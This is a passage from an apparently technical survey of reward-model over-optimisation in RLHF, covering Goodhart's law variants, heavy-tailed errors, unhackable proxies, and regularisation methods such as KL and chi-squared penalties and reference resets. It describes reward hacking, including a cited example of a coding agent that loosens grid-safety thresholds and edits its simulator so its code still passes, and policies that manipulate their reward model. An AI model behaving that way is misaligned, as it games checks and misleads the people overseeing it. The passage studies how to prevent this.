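Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did. The experiments therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't favour either formula.

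The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, and the largest did so much less. With IPO, the largest showed little or no decline. In these methods the policy is also the reward model, so making it larger improves both. The effect of size is therefore consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings that policy size hardly mattered but larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation.

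Longer summaries were part of the problem, and smaller models relied on length more. But penalising length did not remove the hump, and the penalised model did worse at low divergences. Among models of the same size, how accurately the implied rewards ranked pairs of responses had no clear relationship with the win rate, so accuracy did not help in spotting the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a training objective that constrains the model too little. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses in each pair have changed relative to each other. It can therefore improve while both probabilities fall, as they often do in practice, provided the rejected response's falls further. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which the data may not cover. Summaries improved at first even as the preferred responses became less likely, but past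 some point further falls in probability accompanied worse summaries.

### What a gold model cannot show about people

Gao and colleagues distinguish two gaps, one between the reward model and the labels it learned from, and one between those labels and what people actually want. Their experiment measures only the first. Their example of the second is a simulated robot hand from OpenAI's early work on human feedback, which learned to look as if it was grasping a ball because the raters judged it from a camera image. A gold reward model trained on those raters' choices would also have given the hand a high score.

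The riddle is a small example of the problem. The gold model scored the answer about a pothole above "A sponge", and most people would surely disagree. The change from the sponge to the pothole would count as an improvement in Gao and colleagues' data.

Such errors could bias the measured peak in either direction. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same responses, the gold score will keep rising after people have begun to like the responses less, and the measured peak will come too late. But the gold model was also trained on ordinary responses, and may give inaccurate scores to the strange ones that heavy optimisation produces. If it underrates them, some of the measured decline is not real. Aouad and colleagues built their proxies from a different family of models than the gold model, which should make shared errors less likely but doesn't bring the gold model's scores any closer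 to people's preferences.

The formulas therefore don't show how many nats of optimisation it takes before people begin to like the responses less. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work. A first step would be to have people compare responses from a few points on either side of a gold model's peak, which needs far fewer ratings than tracing the whole curve.

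## Goodhart's law: why optimising a proxy selects its errors

The rise and later fall of the true reward is an instance of *Goodhart's law*. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version explains why this happens or how bad it will be. For reward models, how bad it is depends on the kind of error. Some errors only waste part of the optimisation, while others leave the policy worse than it was before training.

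### Four variants of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score also selects for anything besides quality that raised the score. If raters' mistakes have led a reward model to overrate some answers at random, the top-scoring answer is probably both good and overrated.

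In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the score into a range where its relationship with quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will write answers far longer than any the raters saw. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. It describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

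The *causal* variant arises when someone changes the measure without changing what used to produce it. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so the longest of several ordinary answers is likely to be informative. But a policy that has learned to write more can add length without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant apply this variant only to interventions, so it should affect reinforcement learning more than best-of-n, which only chooses among answers the base policy wrote.

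In the *adversarial* variant, an agent with different goals exploits the measure. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A policy that understood its reward model and had its own goals could write answers to manipulate the score. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 policies were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

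### The argument that optimisation will backfire

The case against optimising hard against a single reward model has five premises:

1. The reward model overrates some responses relative to other responses to the same prompt.
2. The policy can produce those responses.
3. Optimisation makes them more common, because it favours high scores whatever their cause.
4. The overrated responses are worse than the ones they displace.
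5. Optimisation continues after this damage outweighs the gains from better responses.

If all five hold, the true reward falls while the proxy reward rises.

Reward models overrate some responses, and the optimisation method affects how often those responses appear. If the base policy produces one of them once in a million samples, best-of-16 can pick it for about one in 62,500 prompts. Reinforcement learning could make the same response common, but only if the policy samples it during training.

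Errors in the reward model matter when they are large enough to lift a response's score above those of its competitors. Overrated responses that still score below the policy's average usually become rarer during optimisation.

Developers could stop at the peak, but they can't find it from the proxy reward alone.

The remaining premise is that overrated responses are worse than the ones they displace. This can be false, though people often assume it, and most of the theory in this area concerns when it is true.

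### Errors unrelated to quality

Let X be a response's true reward and Z the reward model's error, so that the score is X + Z. Assume that both are normally distributed with mean zero and independent of each other. To find the average true reward of responses with a given score s, split X into a multiple of the score and a remainder:

X = k(X + Z) + [X − k(X + Z)].

The covariance between the remainder and the score is Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero when

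k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so with this k the remainder averages zero at every score. The average true reward at score s is therefore k·s. If the true reward and the error both have a variance of 1, then k is one half, and on average half of any high score is error.

| Samples (n) | Proxy reward of the chosen response | Its true reward | True reward with a perfect reward model |
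|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The proxy reward rises twice as much as the true reward, and the noise removes about 30% of the gain that a perfect reward model would have given. But the true reward keeps rising. Even if the error had nine times the variance of the true reward, best-of-16 would still gain 0.56. Because their gold scores fell, Gao and colleagues likewise concluded that noise of this kind could not be the whole explanation. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. They also point out that retraining the reward model in stages, which their formula predicts will raise the gold score, would not reduce the regressional part.

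*Embedded Agency* describes regressional errors as the easiest kind to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here that means multiplying each score by k. If every score is equally noisy, this corrects the developers' expectations but doesn't change which response they choose, because the scores stay in the same order. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 4 implies an average true reward of 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, whereas a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 implies 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. It would therefore be useful to know how uncertain each score is, which ensembles are meant to estimate.

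Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal case to errors that are correlated with the true reward. If a is the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then k becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which guarantees that k is positive. Without that assumption, k can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, true reward falls by 0.25 on average for each extra point of proxy reward, so optimisation does harm from the first step. Under a normal distribution, the average true reward is a straight-line function of the proxy reward, so it can't rise and then fall.

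Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that the correlation between proxy and true reward can fall while the true reward is still improving, which can mislead anyone who monitors the correlation. They call this *benign* Goodhart. In the example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 over all responses but only 0.30 among the top-scoring 1%, and it tends to zero as the score threshold rises.

### Rare but enormous errors

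Results change when the errors aren't normally distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless, from a *strong* one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer.

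*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what this implies for RLHF with a KL constraint. An error is *heavy-tailed* if, as t grows, the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, and errors that follow a power law are heavy-tailed.

Take a reward model that overrates a response by more than t points with probability 1/t². The base policy then gives responses overrated by more than 1,000 points once in a million tries. A new policy behaves like the base policy 99% of the time and gives one of these responses the other 1%. Its average proxy reward is at least 10 points higher, and its KL divergence from the base policy is

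0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99),

or about 0.08 nats. The policy can do even better with more extreme errors. If it gives responses overrated by more than 100,000 points 0.01% of the time, it again gains at least 10 points, for about 0.001 nats. With a light tail such as e^(−t), the same gain would cost about 10 nats, however rare the responses.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward within any KL limit above zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can barely improve it. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, because the policy gets a very high proxy score but is no better than the base policy. They proved that such policies exist, not that training would find them. But under a fixed KL limit, there is an incentive to exploit enormous errors in the proxy,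 because they raise the score much more than quality does for the same KL divergence.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward do little harm. Under a KL penalty, the error multiplies each response's probability by exp(error/λ). Because the error is independent, this factor doesn't change the distribution of the true reward, so the policy does as well as it would with a perfect reward model and the same λ, though it moves further from the base policy. If the true reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variances, half the KL divergence comes from optimising the error.

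To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

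Because sampling rarely finds extreme cases, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the average Llama text, and the Llama model was extremely unlikely to generate it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points but diverge from the Llama model by 13 nats, a very large divergence for so small a gain.

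This is reassuring but limited evidence. Kwa and colleagues could measure only the score, and had to infer from its light tail that the error is light-tailed too. Their search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and both models are small by current standards. If the true reward is bounded, developers can rule out this failure by bounding the score as well, because the error then can't be heavy-tailed.

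### Errors that fall on worse responses

Errors that are independent of quality can't make the optimised policy worse than the base policy, whether their tails are heavy or light. A better response is at least as likely as a worse one to exceed any given score, so selecting high scores may stop helping but can't favour worse responses. If the true reward falls below that of the base policy, the errors must be related to quality.

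Kwa and colleagues think this is why Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though reward models seem to have light tails. They admit that independence "seems to be violated in practice", and they give a counterexample to one tempting way of weakening the independence assumption. In the counterexample, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a normal error with standard deviation 2, and the reward model scores all other responses perfectly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, so the reward model seems quite trustworthy.

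| Keep responses that score above | Share kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.32 |

Excellent responses are rare, and mediocre ones with large errors soon outnumber them among the high scores. This produces over-optimisation without a heavy tail or any average bias. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit for ever higher thresholds at 0. It is actually 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest errors to get through. With independent light-tailed errors, the average could rise without limit.)

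Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a harsher case, in which true rewards are never below zero and errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger on worse responses. As the threshold m rises, the average true reward falls to zero, the worst possible value. When errors depend on quality in this way, a lighter tail can be more dangerous than a heavier one. The average falls in proportion to 1/m² for one distribution, compared with 1/m for a heavier-tailed one, because with the lighter tail a huge error is a stronger sign that the response is bad.

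### Running out of room

The true reward can also fall because a policy must make trade-offs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward depends on how far along that direction its point lies.

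A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Suppose an answer can contain accurate content and flattery, but space is limited, so accuracy plus half the flattery can't exceed 1. The true reward is accuracy, and the proxy is accuracy plus flattery. The directions that increase these two rewards fastest are 45 degrees apart. Starting from zero, the policy raises the proxy fastest by increasing accuracy and flattery equally, until each reaches 2/3 and the space runs out. After that, it can raise the proxy only by moving along the boundary, giving up half a point of accuracy for each point of flattery. It ends with a flattery of 2 and no accuracy. The proxy has gone from 0 to 1.33 to 2, and the true reward from 0 to 0.67 and back to 0.

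The proxy in this example overvalued flattery from the start and never got worse, but the error did no harm until flattery began to crowd out accuracy. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the related case in which the proxy omits some of the things people value, and derive conditions under which optimising the proxy indefinitely drives overall value arbitrarily low.

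Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such declines are in small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated true rewards and a range of proxies for each. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, so a wrong proxy often causes no decline. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it can't be carried over to language models. Declines were more likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was larger.

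They also derived a rule for stopping in time. If the angle is at most θ, the policy should stop when the proxy gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the flattery example this threshold is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance at first and by 0.45 along the boundary, so the rule stops the policy at the corner. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it is conservative and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires an upper limit on the angle, which nobody knows for a real reward model.

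### Could a proxy be entirely safe?

A proxy is safe to optimise in any way if no change of policy can raise its average while lowering the average true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy *unhackable*. It proves that, if the policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value.

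Even when a reward model has perfect test accuracy, a change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Suppose three responses are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.6 and 1, so it orders every pair correctly. A policy that gives the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time has an average proxy reward and an average true reward of 0.55. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle response raises the proxy reward to 0.6 but lowers the true reward to 0.5.

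The proof compares each policy with mixtures of the best and worst policies. If the true reward and the proxy are unhackable and neither is constant, they must share a best and a worst policy. Under each reward function, every other policy is worth the same as some mixture of these. If the mixture for a policy differs between the two functions, a policy halfway between the two mixtures beats it under one function and loses to it under the other. An unhackable proxy must therefore match every policy to the same mixture as the true reward does, so it ranks all policies in the same order.

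The same theorem applies even if we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward. The result changes for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for only two of the rooms is unhackable, but rewarding it for only one is hackable, because cleaning that room alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two. They state that a finite list always allows a nontrivial unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the points representing the policies must not all lie on one line.

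Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that unhackability is a very demanding standard. Their definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy misorders, even if no training run would go from one to the other. Fully optimising the proxy over the three responses above would still return the best one. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should use learned rewards to find a policy in a controlled setting and then validate it before deployment, rather than treat the reward as a specification of what they want.

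Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more pessimistically that when systems are rewarded for outcomes rather than actions, very capable ones can do serious damage where incompetent ones would do little. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes.

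They ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain if a fully capable optimiser is to stay above some safety threshold. Their lower bound is

(1/p) × D,

where p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses, one that succeeds as often as the safety threshold requires and one that succeeds about as often as optimising an arbitrary reward would. If these rates are 0.5 and 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so they have to identify about 1/p good ones to be confident that at least one is. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A single comparison supplies at most one.

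The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about the others. Reward models are useful because similar responses tend to deserve similar scores. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells with equal rewards. They argue that p may be just as small for a whole cell, but this requires similar outcomes to be attainable or unattainable together. Millions of bits may not be prohibitive either, because the bound includes all the information the reward model has about human preferences, including what it learned from its pretraining text. The theorem is best read as a warning about objectives that lack general structure, which human preferences surely have to some degree.

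Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the optimisation is weak enough.

### When the true reward starts to fall

For policies that are optimal under a KL penalty, there is an exact test for whether more optimisation will help. Write s for 1/λ, so that a larger s means stronger optimisation. It follows from the exponential formula for the optimal policy that, as s increases, the probability of a response grows at a rate equal to that probability times (its proxy reward − the policy's average proxy reward). Multiplying by the true reward and adding up over all responses gives

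rate of change of the average true reward = Cov(true reward, proxy reward),

where the covariance is over the *current* policy's responses. The true reward falls exactly when higher-scoring responses are worse on average among those the policy now gives.

If the reward model puts all the responses to a prompt in the right order, the covariance can't be negative, so this kind of optimisation never lowers the true reward. If the error is independent of the true reward, the covariance equals the variance of the true reward, which can't be negative either. The true reward can fall only if the reward model misorders some responses and the policy gives them often enough to make the covariance negative.

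*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a small example to show how much it matters where a proxy misorders outputs. In the example, a model can give five outputs, and two proxies score them.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
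| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both proxies have the same largest error, 0.9. Proxy A makes it on the rarest output and proxy B on the most common one. Over the base policy's outputs, proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward, and proxy B has one of −0.43. Best-of-n gives these average true rewards:

| Samples (n) | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
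| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The true reward more than doubles and then collapses as we optimise proxy A, but it falls from the start with proxy B. A test on ordinary outputs would immediately show that proxy B is flawed, but proxy A would look excellent.

Moving all the probability to output e takes log 200, or 5.3 nats, of KL divergence, while moving it to output a takes only log 2, or 0.7 nats. At about 0.7 nats, the optimal policy for proxy A has a true reward of 0.64, while the optimal policy for proxy B can already give the worthless output every time. Limiting the KL divergence therefore protects far better against errors on rare outputs than on common ones.

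Wahi also gives a general bound. If all the errors lie within a range of width M, the gap between the average proxy and true rewards can grow by at most M × √(KL/2). At 0.7 nats, this limit is nearly 0.6 for both proxies, but the gap actually grows by about 0.07 for proxy A and 0.46 for proxy B. A bound based only on the size of the errors therefore can't be used to tell a harmless proxy from a harmful one.

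The result also depends on the optimisation method. Wahi includes a restricted method that can only shift probability along one fixed pattern, and only up to a limit, as a stand-in for changing a prompt. At that limit, the true reward is 0.60 with proxy A, because the method can't put all the probability on output e. With proxy B, it is 0.04. Some errors make the true reward fall and then rise, one of the possible patterns Wahi lists from earlier work on best-of-n.

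Developers can't calculate the covariance from the reward model's scores alone, because it also depends on the true reward. They can estimate it by having people rate a sample of the current policy's responses. A sample from the base policy would miss errors like proxy A's.

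## Keeping the optimised model close to its starting point

*Policy regularisation* penalises the policy for moving away from the base policy, because the reward model's scores are most reliable near it. Developers can use it without collecting new labels or knowing where the reward model's errors are.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

A KL penalty protects well against errors on rare responses, but it also holds back rare responses that are excellent.

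Suppose 98% of the base policy's responses are ordinary, with a true reward of 0 and a score of 0. Another 1% are brilliant, with a true reward of 2, and the last 1% are fluent nonsense, with a true reward of −2. The reward model gives both rare kinds a score of 2. The optimal policy produces each of them 6.6% of the time when the penalty weight λ is 1, and 26% of the time when λ is 0.5. The two kinds are equally common at every λ because the optimal policy depends only on the score and the base probability. Raising λ suppresses the brilliant responses as much as the nonsense, and lowering it makes both more common, so the average true reward stays at 0.

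The main argument for the KL penalty is that it has little downside and often prevents a severe loss of performance. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using another language model as the judge. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without regularisation, but rose to 55.5% with the penalty. When a simple rule checked the answers instead, there was less to exploit and the penalty could lower accuracy. A smaller model reached 52.1% without it and 44.2% with it. This may explain why the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, while the team behind Kimi K2 kept it.

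Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty improved the gold score no more than early stopping did. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, no KL limit prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

### A lower bound on the true improvement

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out when staying close to the base policy guarantees an improvement. They call a reward function a proxy only if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the base policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

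This definition is narrower than the usual one. A policy that loses most of its gains through over-optimisation doesn't count if it still beats the base policy. But the definition allows the proxy to be completely wrong about behaviour that the base policy never shows, which is common in practice. One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But an optimised car stops on the slip road and blocks everyone behind it so that traffic on the motorway can move faster.

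Their bound measures both gains over the base policy in standard deviations, calculated from the base policy's behaviour:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the optimised policy's responses.

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain is therefore at most r × (true gain) + √(1 − r²) · √χ², which rearranges to the bound.

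Suppose the proxy gain is 1.5 and χ² is 4. If the correlation is 0.8, the square root is √(0.36 × 4) = 1.2, so the true reward must rise by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5, the square root is 1.73 and the bound is −0.46, so the true reward may fall. With this proxy gain and χ², the correlation must exceed 0.66 to guarantee that the true reward rises.

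Best-of-10 produces almost exactly this much optimisation if the scores are normally distributed. The chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which grows much faster than the proxy gain. With a correlation of 0.8, the bound gives:

| Samples (n) | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if both rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
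| 10 | 1.54 | 4.3 | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24.3 | none | 1.80 |

The guarantee disappears after 21 samples, even though the true reward would keep rising if the errors were harmless. The bound is so conservative because it must hold for any errors compatible with the correlation, including errors concentrated on the responses that optimisation selects.

### Chi-squared penalties and the states a policy visits

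Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL penalty with λ√χ², where λ is the standard deviation of the proxy times √(1 − r²). The chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, 1% of the policy's responses were hugely overrated ones that the base policy gave once in a million tries. That policy's KL divergence was only 0.08 nats, but its chi-squared divergence was about 100. Raising a response from 1% to 10% seems far less alarming, yet it gives a higher KL divergence of 0.14 nats and a chi-squared divergence of only 0.8.

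Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend measuring how far a policy diverges from the base policy in the situations it reaches, as well as in the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts out of the healthy range. They proved that penalties based only on actions can't guarantee an improvement in general. The two approaches are equivalent when a language model gives one response to one prompt, but they expect this to change as developers train agents over many turns with tools.

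To estimate how far the situations the policy visits have shifted, they trained a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's. They compared the penalties in five environments. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy ignores the political cost of lockdowns. In the gridworld, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler and see them all as watered. The numbers are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

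| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Applying the penalty to states rather than actions made the most difference in the glucose and tomato environments. A chi-squared penalty on actions alone scored −74.8 in glucose and 6.24 in tomato, no better than a KL penalty.

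The RLHF experiment used a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, a proxy reward model of 70 million and a gold reward model of 8 billion. The median gold scores with the chi-squared and KL penalties differed little, but chi-squared was more dependable. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained policy's responses to the base policy's between 52% and 54% of the time in all five chi-squared runs. With KL the range was 12% to 54%, because one run collapsed. The trained policy also beat the base policy's gold score at five chi-squared penalty strengths, covering a hundredfold range, but at only two KL strengths.

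For all these results, the researchers used the true reward to find the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer can't do. The theory includes a formula for the strength, but in the traffic, glucose and tomato environments the best strength was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation. The formula gives that value only when the correlation is 0.98.

### Who knows the correlation?

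The bound and the formula both require r, which depends on the unobserved true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. But measuring that error also requires the true reward. Training on comparisons doesn't keep the error small, because it doesn't determine the scale of the scores or the constant added to them for each prompt.

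Developers could ask people to rate a sample of the base policy's responses and correlate the ratings with the reward model's scores. If half the variance in the ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.57, so the developers would be too cautious. A bias shared by the raters and the reward model would raise the correlation and make the developers less cautious than they should be, and they couldn't detect it from the data.

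The correlation should also be measured within prompts. In the earlier example, the judge picked the worse answer to both an easy and a hard question, yet its overall correlation with the true reward was 0.95. Choosing the answers it scores highest lowers the true reward by 0.16 standard deviations, close to the largest fall the bound allows, 0.17. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards shows that the correlation within prompts is −1. The subtraction doesn't change any gain, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives.

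Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimise over all the true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. For each policy, they find the reward function in this set that makes the policy look worst, then train the policy to do as well as possible against it. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst-case true gain is

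r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The first term is the part of the true reward that follows the proxy. The rest is uncorrelated with the proxy under the base policy, and in the worst case it falls as much as the change of policy allows. With a proxy gain of 1.5 and χ² of 4, the worst case for the true reward is a gain of 0.41 at a correlation of 0.8 and a loss of 0.40 at 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives a gain of 0.375 and a loss of 0.46. The new formula is more precise, but both become positive at a correlation of 0.66, so the new one doesn't guarantee an improvement for any additional policies.

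Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the chi-squared method in all five environments, and higher average rewards with less variation over a wide range of correlations. They also give a version for when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time. The weights in the worst-case reward then show which kind of mistake would hurt the policy most.

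Developers still have to choose r. A low value is safe, because a higher real correlation only improves the worst case, but the policy will then improve less than it could have. The method also gives no guarantee for behaviour that the base policy never shows, since the true reward for it could be arbitrarily bad.

### Moving the reference point

The reference policy for a KL penalty can change during training. With *reference resets*, developers start with the base policy as the reference, periodically replace it with the current policy, and measure the penalty from there.

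In theory, starting each round from the previous round's result should be equivalent to using a weaker penalty. The first round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/λ), where r here is the response's score. The second round multiplies the result by the same factor, for a total of exp(2r/λ). After i rounds, the optimal policy is the same as after a single round with a penalty weight of λ/i.

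In practice, resets worked much better. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold reward model to compare the results with reference summaries. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only the strongest of the four policies did not benefit, with a win rate of 82.5% using a fixed reference model and 82.0% using resets. None of the fixed penalties they tried on the 1-billion-parameter model, however weak, matched the resets.

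Resets give up the original anchor, the base policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps it and also anchors each update to the current policy. Ordinary PPO already does both, using a KL penalty to keep the policy near the base policy and prevent reward hacking, and a limit on the size of each update to keep training stable. These two restraints can conflict. If both were KL penalties of equal strength, for instance, they would pull the policy towards the geometric mean of the base and current policies. A good response whose probability had risen from 1% to 16% in training would be pulled back towards 4%, before accounting for its reward. The paper's method balances the two restraints explicitly in one objective, which reduces to a weighted form of ordinary fine-tuning. The paper reports better and more stable results than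 standard RLHF on a range of benchmarks.

### Steering towards flat regions

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets work because they lead training to flatter regions. A policy is in a *sharp* region if small changes to its weights would greatly change its average score, and in a *flat* region otherwise. Penalising the size of the gradient also leads to flat regions. The argument for preferring them is that similar responses tend to get similar scores there. If similar responses really deserve similar rewards, then any large difference between their scores must be an error in the reward model.

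They also derived the minimum cost of such errors. Suppose that for 10% of the pairs of responses a policy gives, the true rewards differ by at most 0.2 but the scores differ by more than 3. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss must then exceed that of the true reward by at least

2 × (σ(3) − σ(0.2))² × 0.1 = 0.03.

During training with resets, the gradient jumped after each reset and then shrank once the reward had levelled off. The reward model's loss on the policy's current responses shrank with it. The abstract of *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, another version of this work, states that resets "implicitly use" gradient regularisation. The evidence is that the gradient and the loss shrank together, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't rule out others.

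A more direct test is to penalise large gradients, with no KL penalty. The system computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly in that direction and computes it again. The difference shows which changes to the weights would make the gradient larger, and the update avoids them. In one experiment, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, still far less than the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

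The table gives win rates against reference responses for general instructions, and test accuracy for school mathematics.

| Task and reward | Policy size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
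| Mathematics, fixed rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
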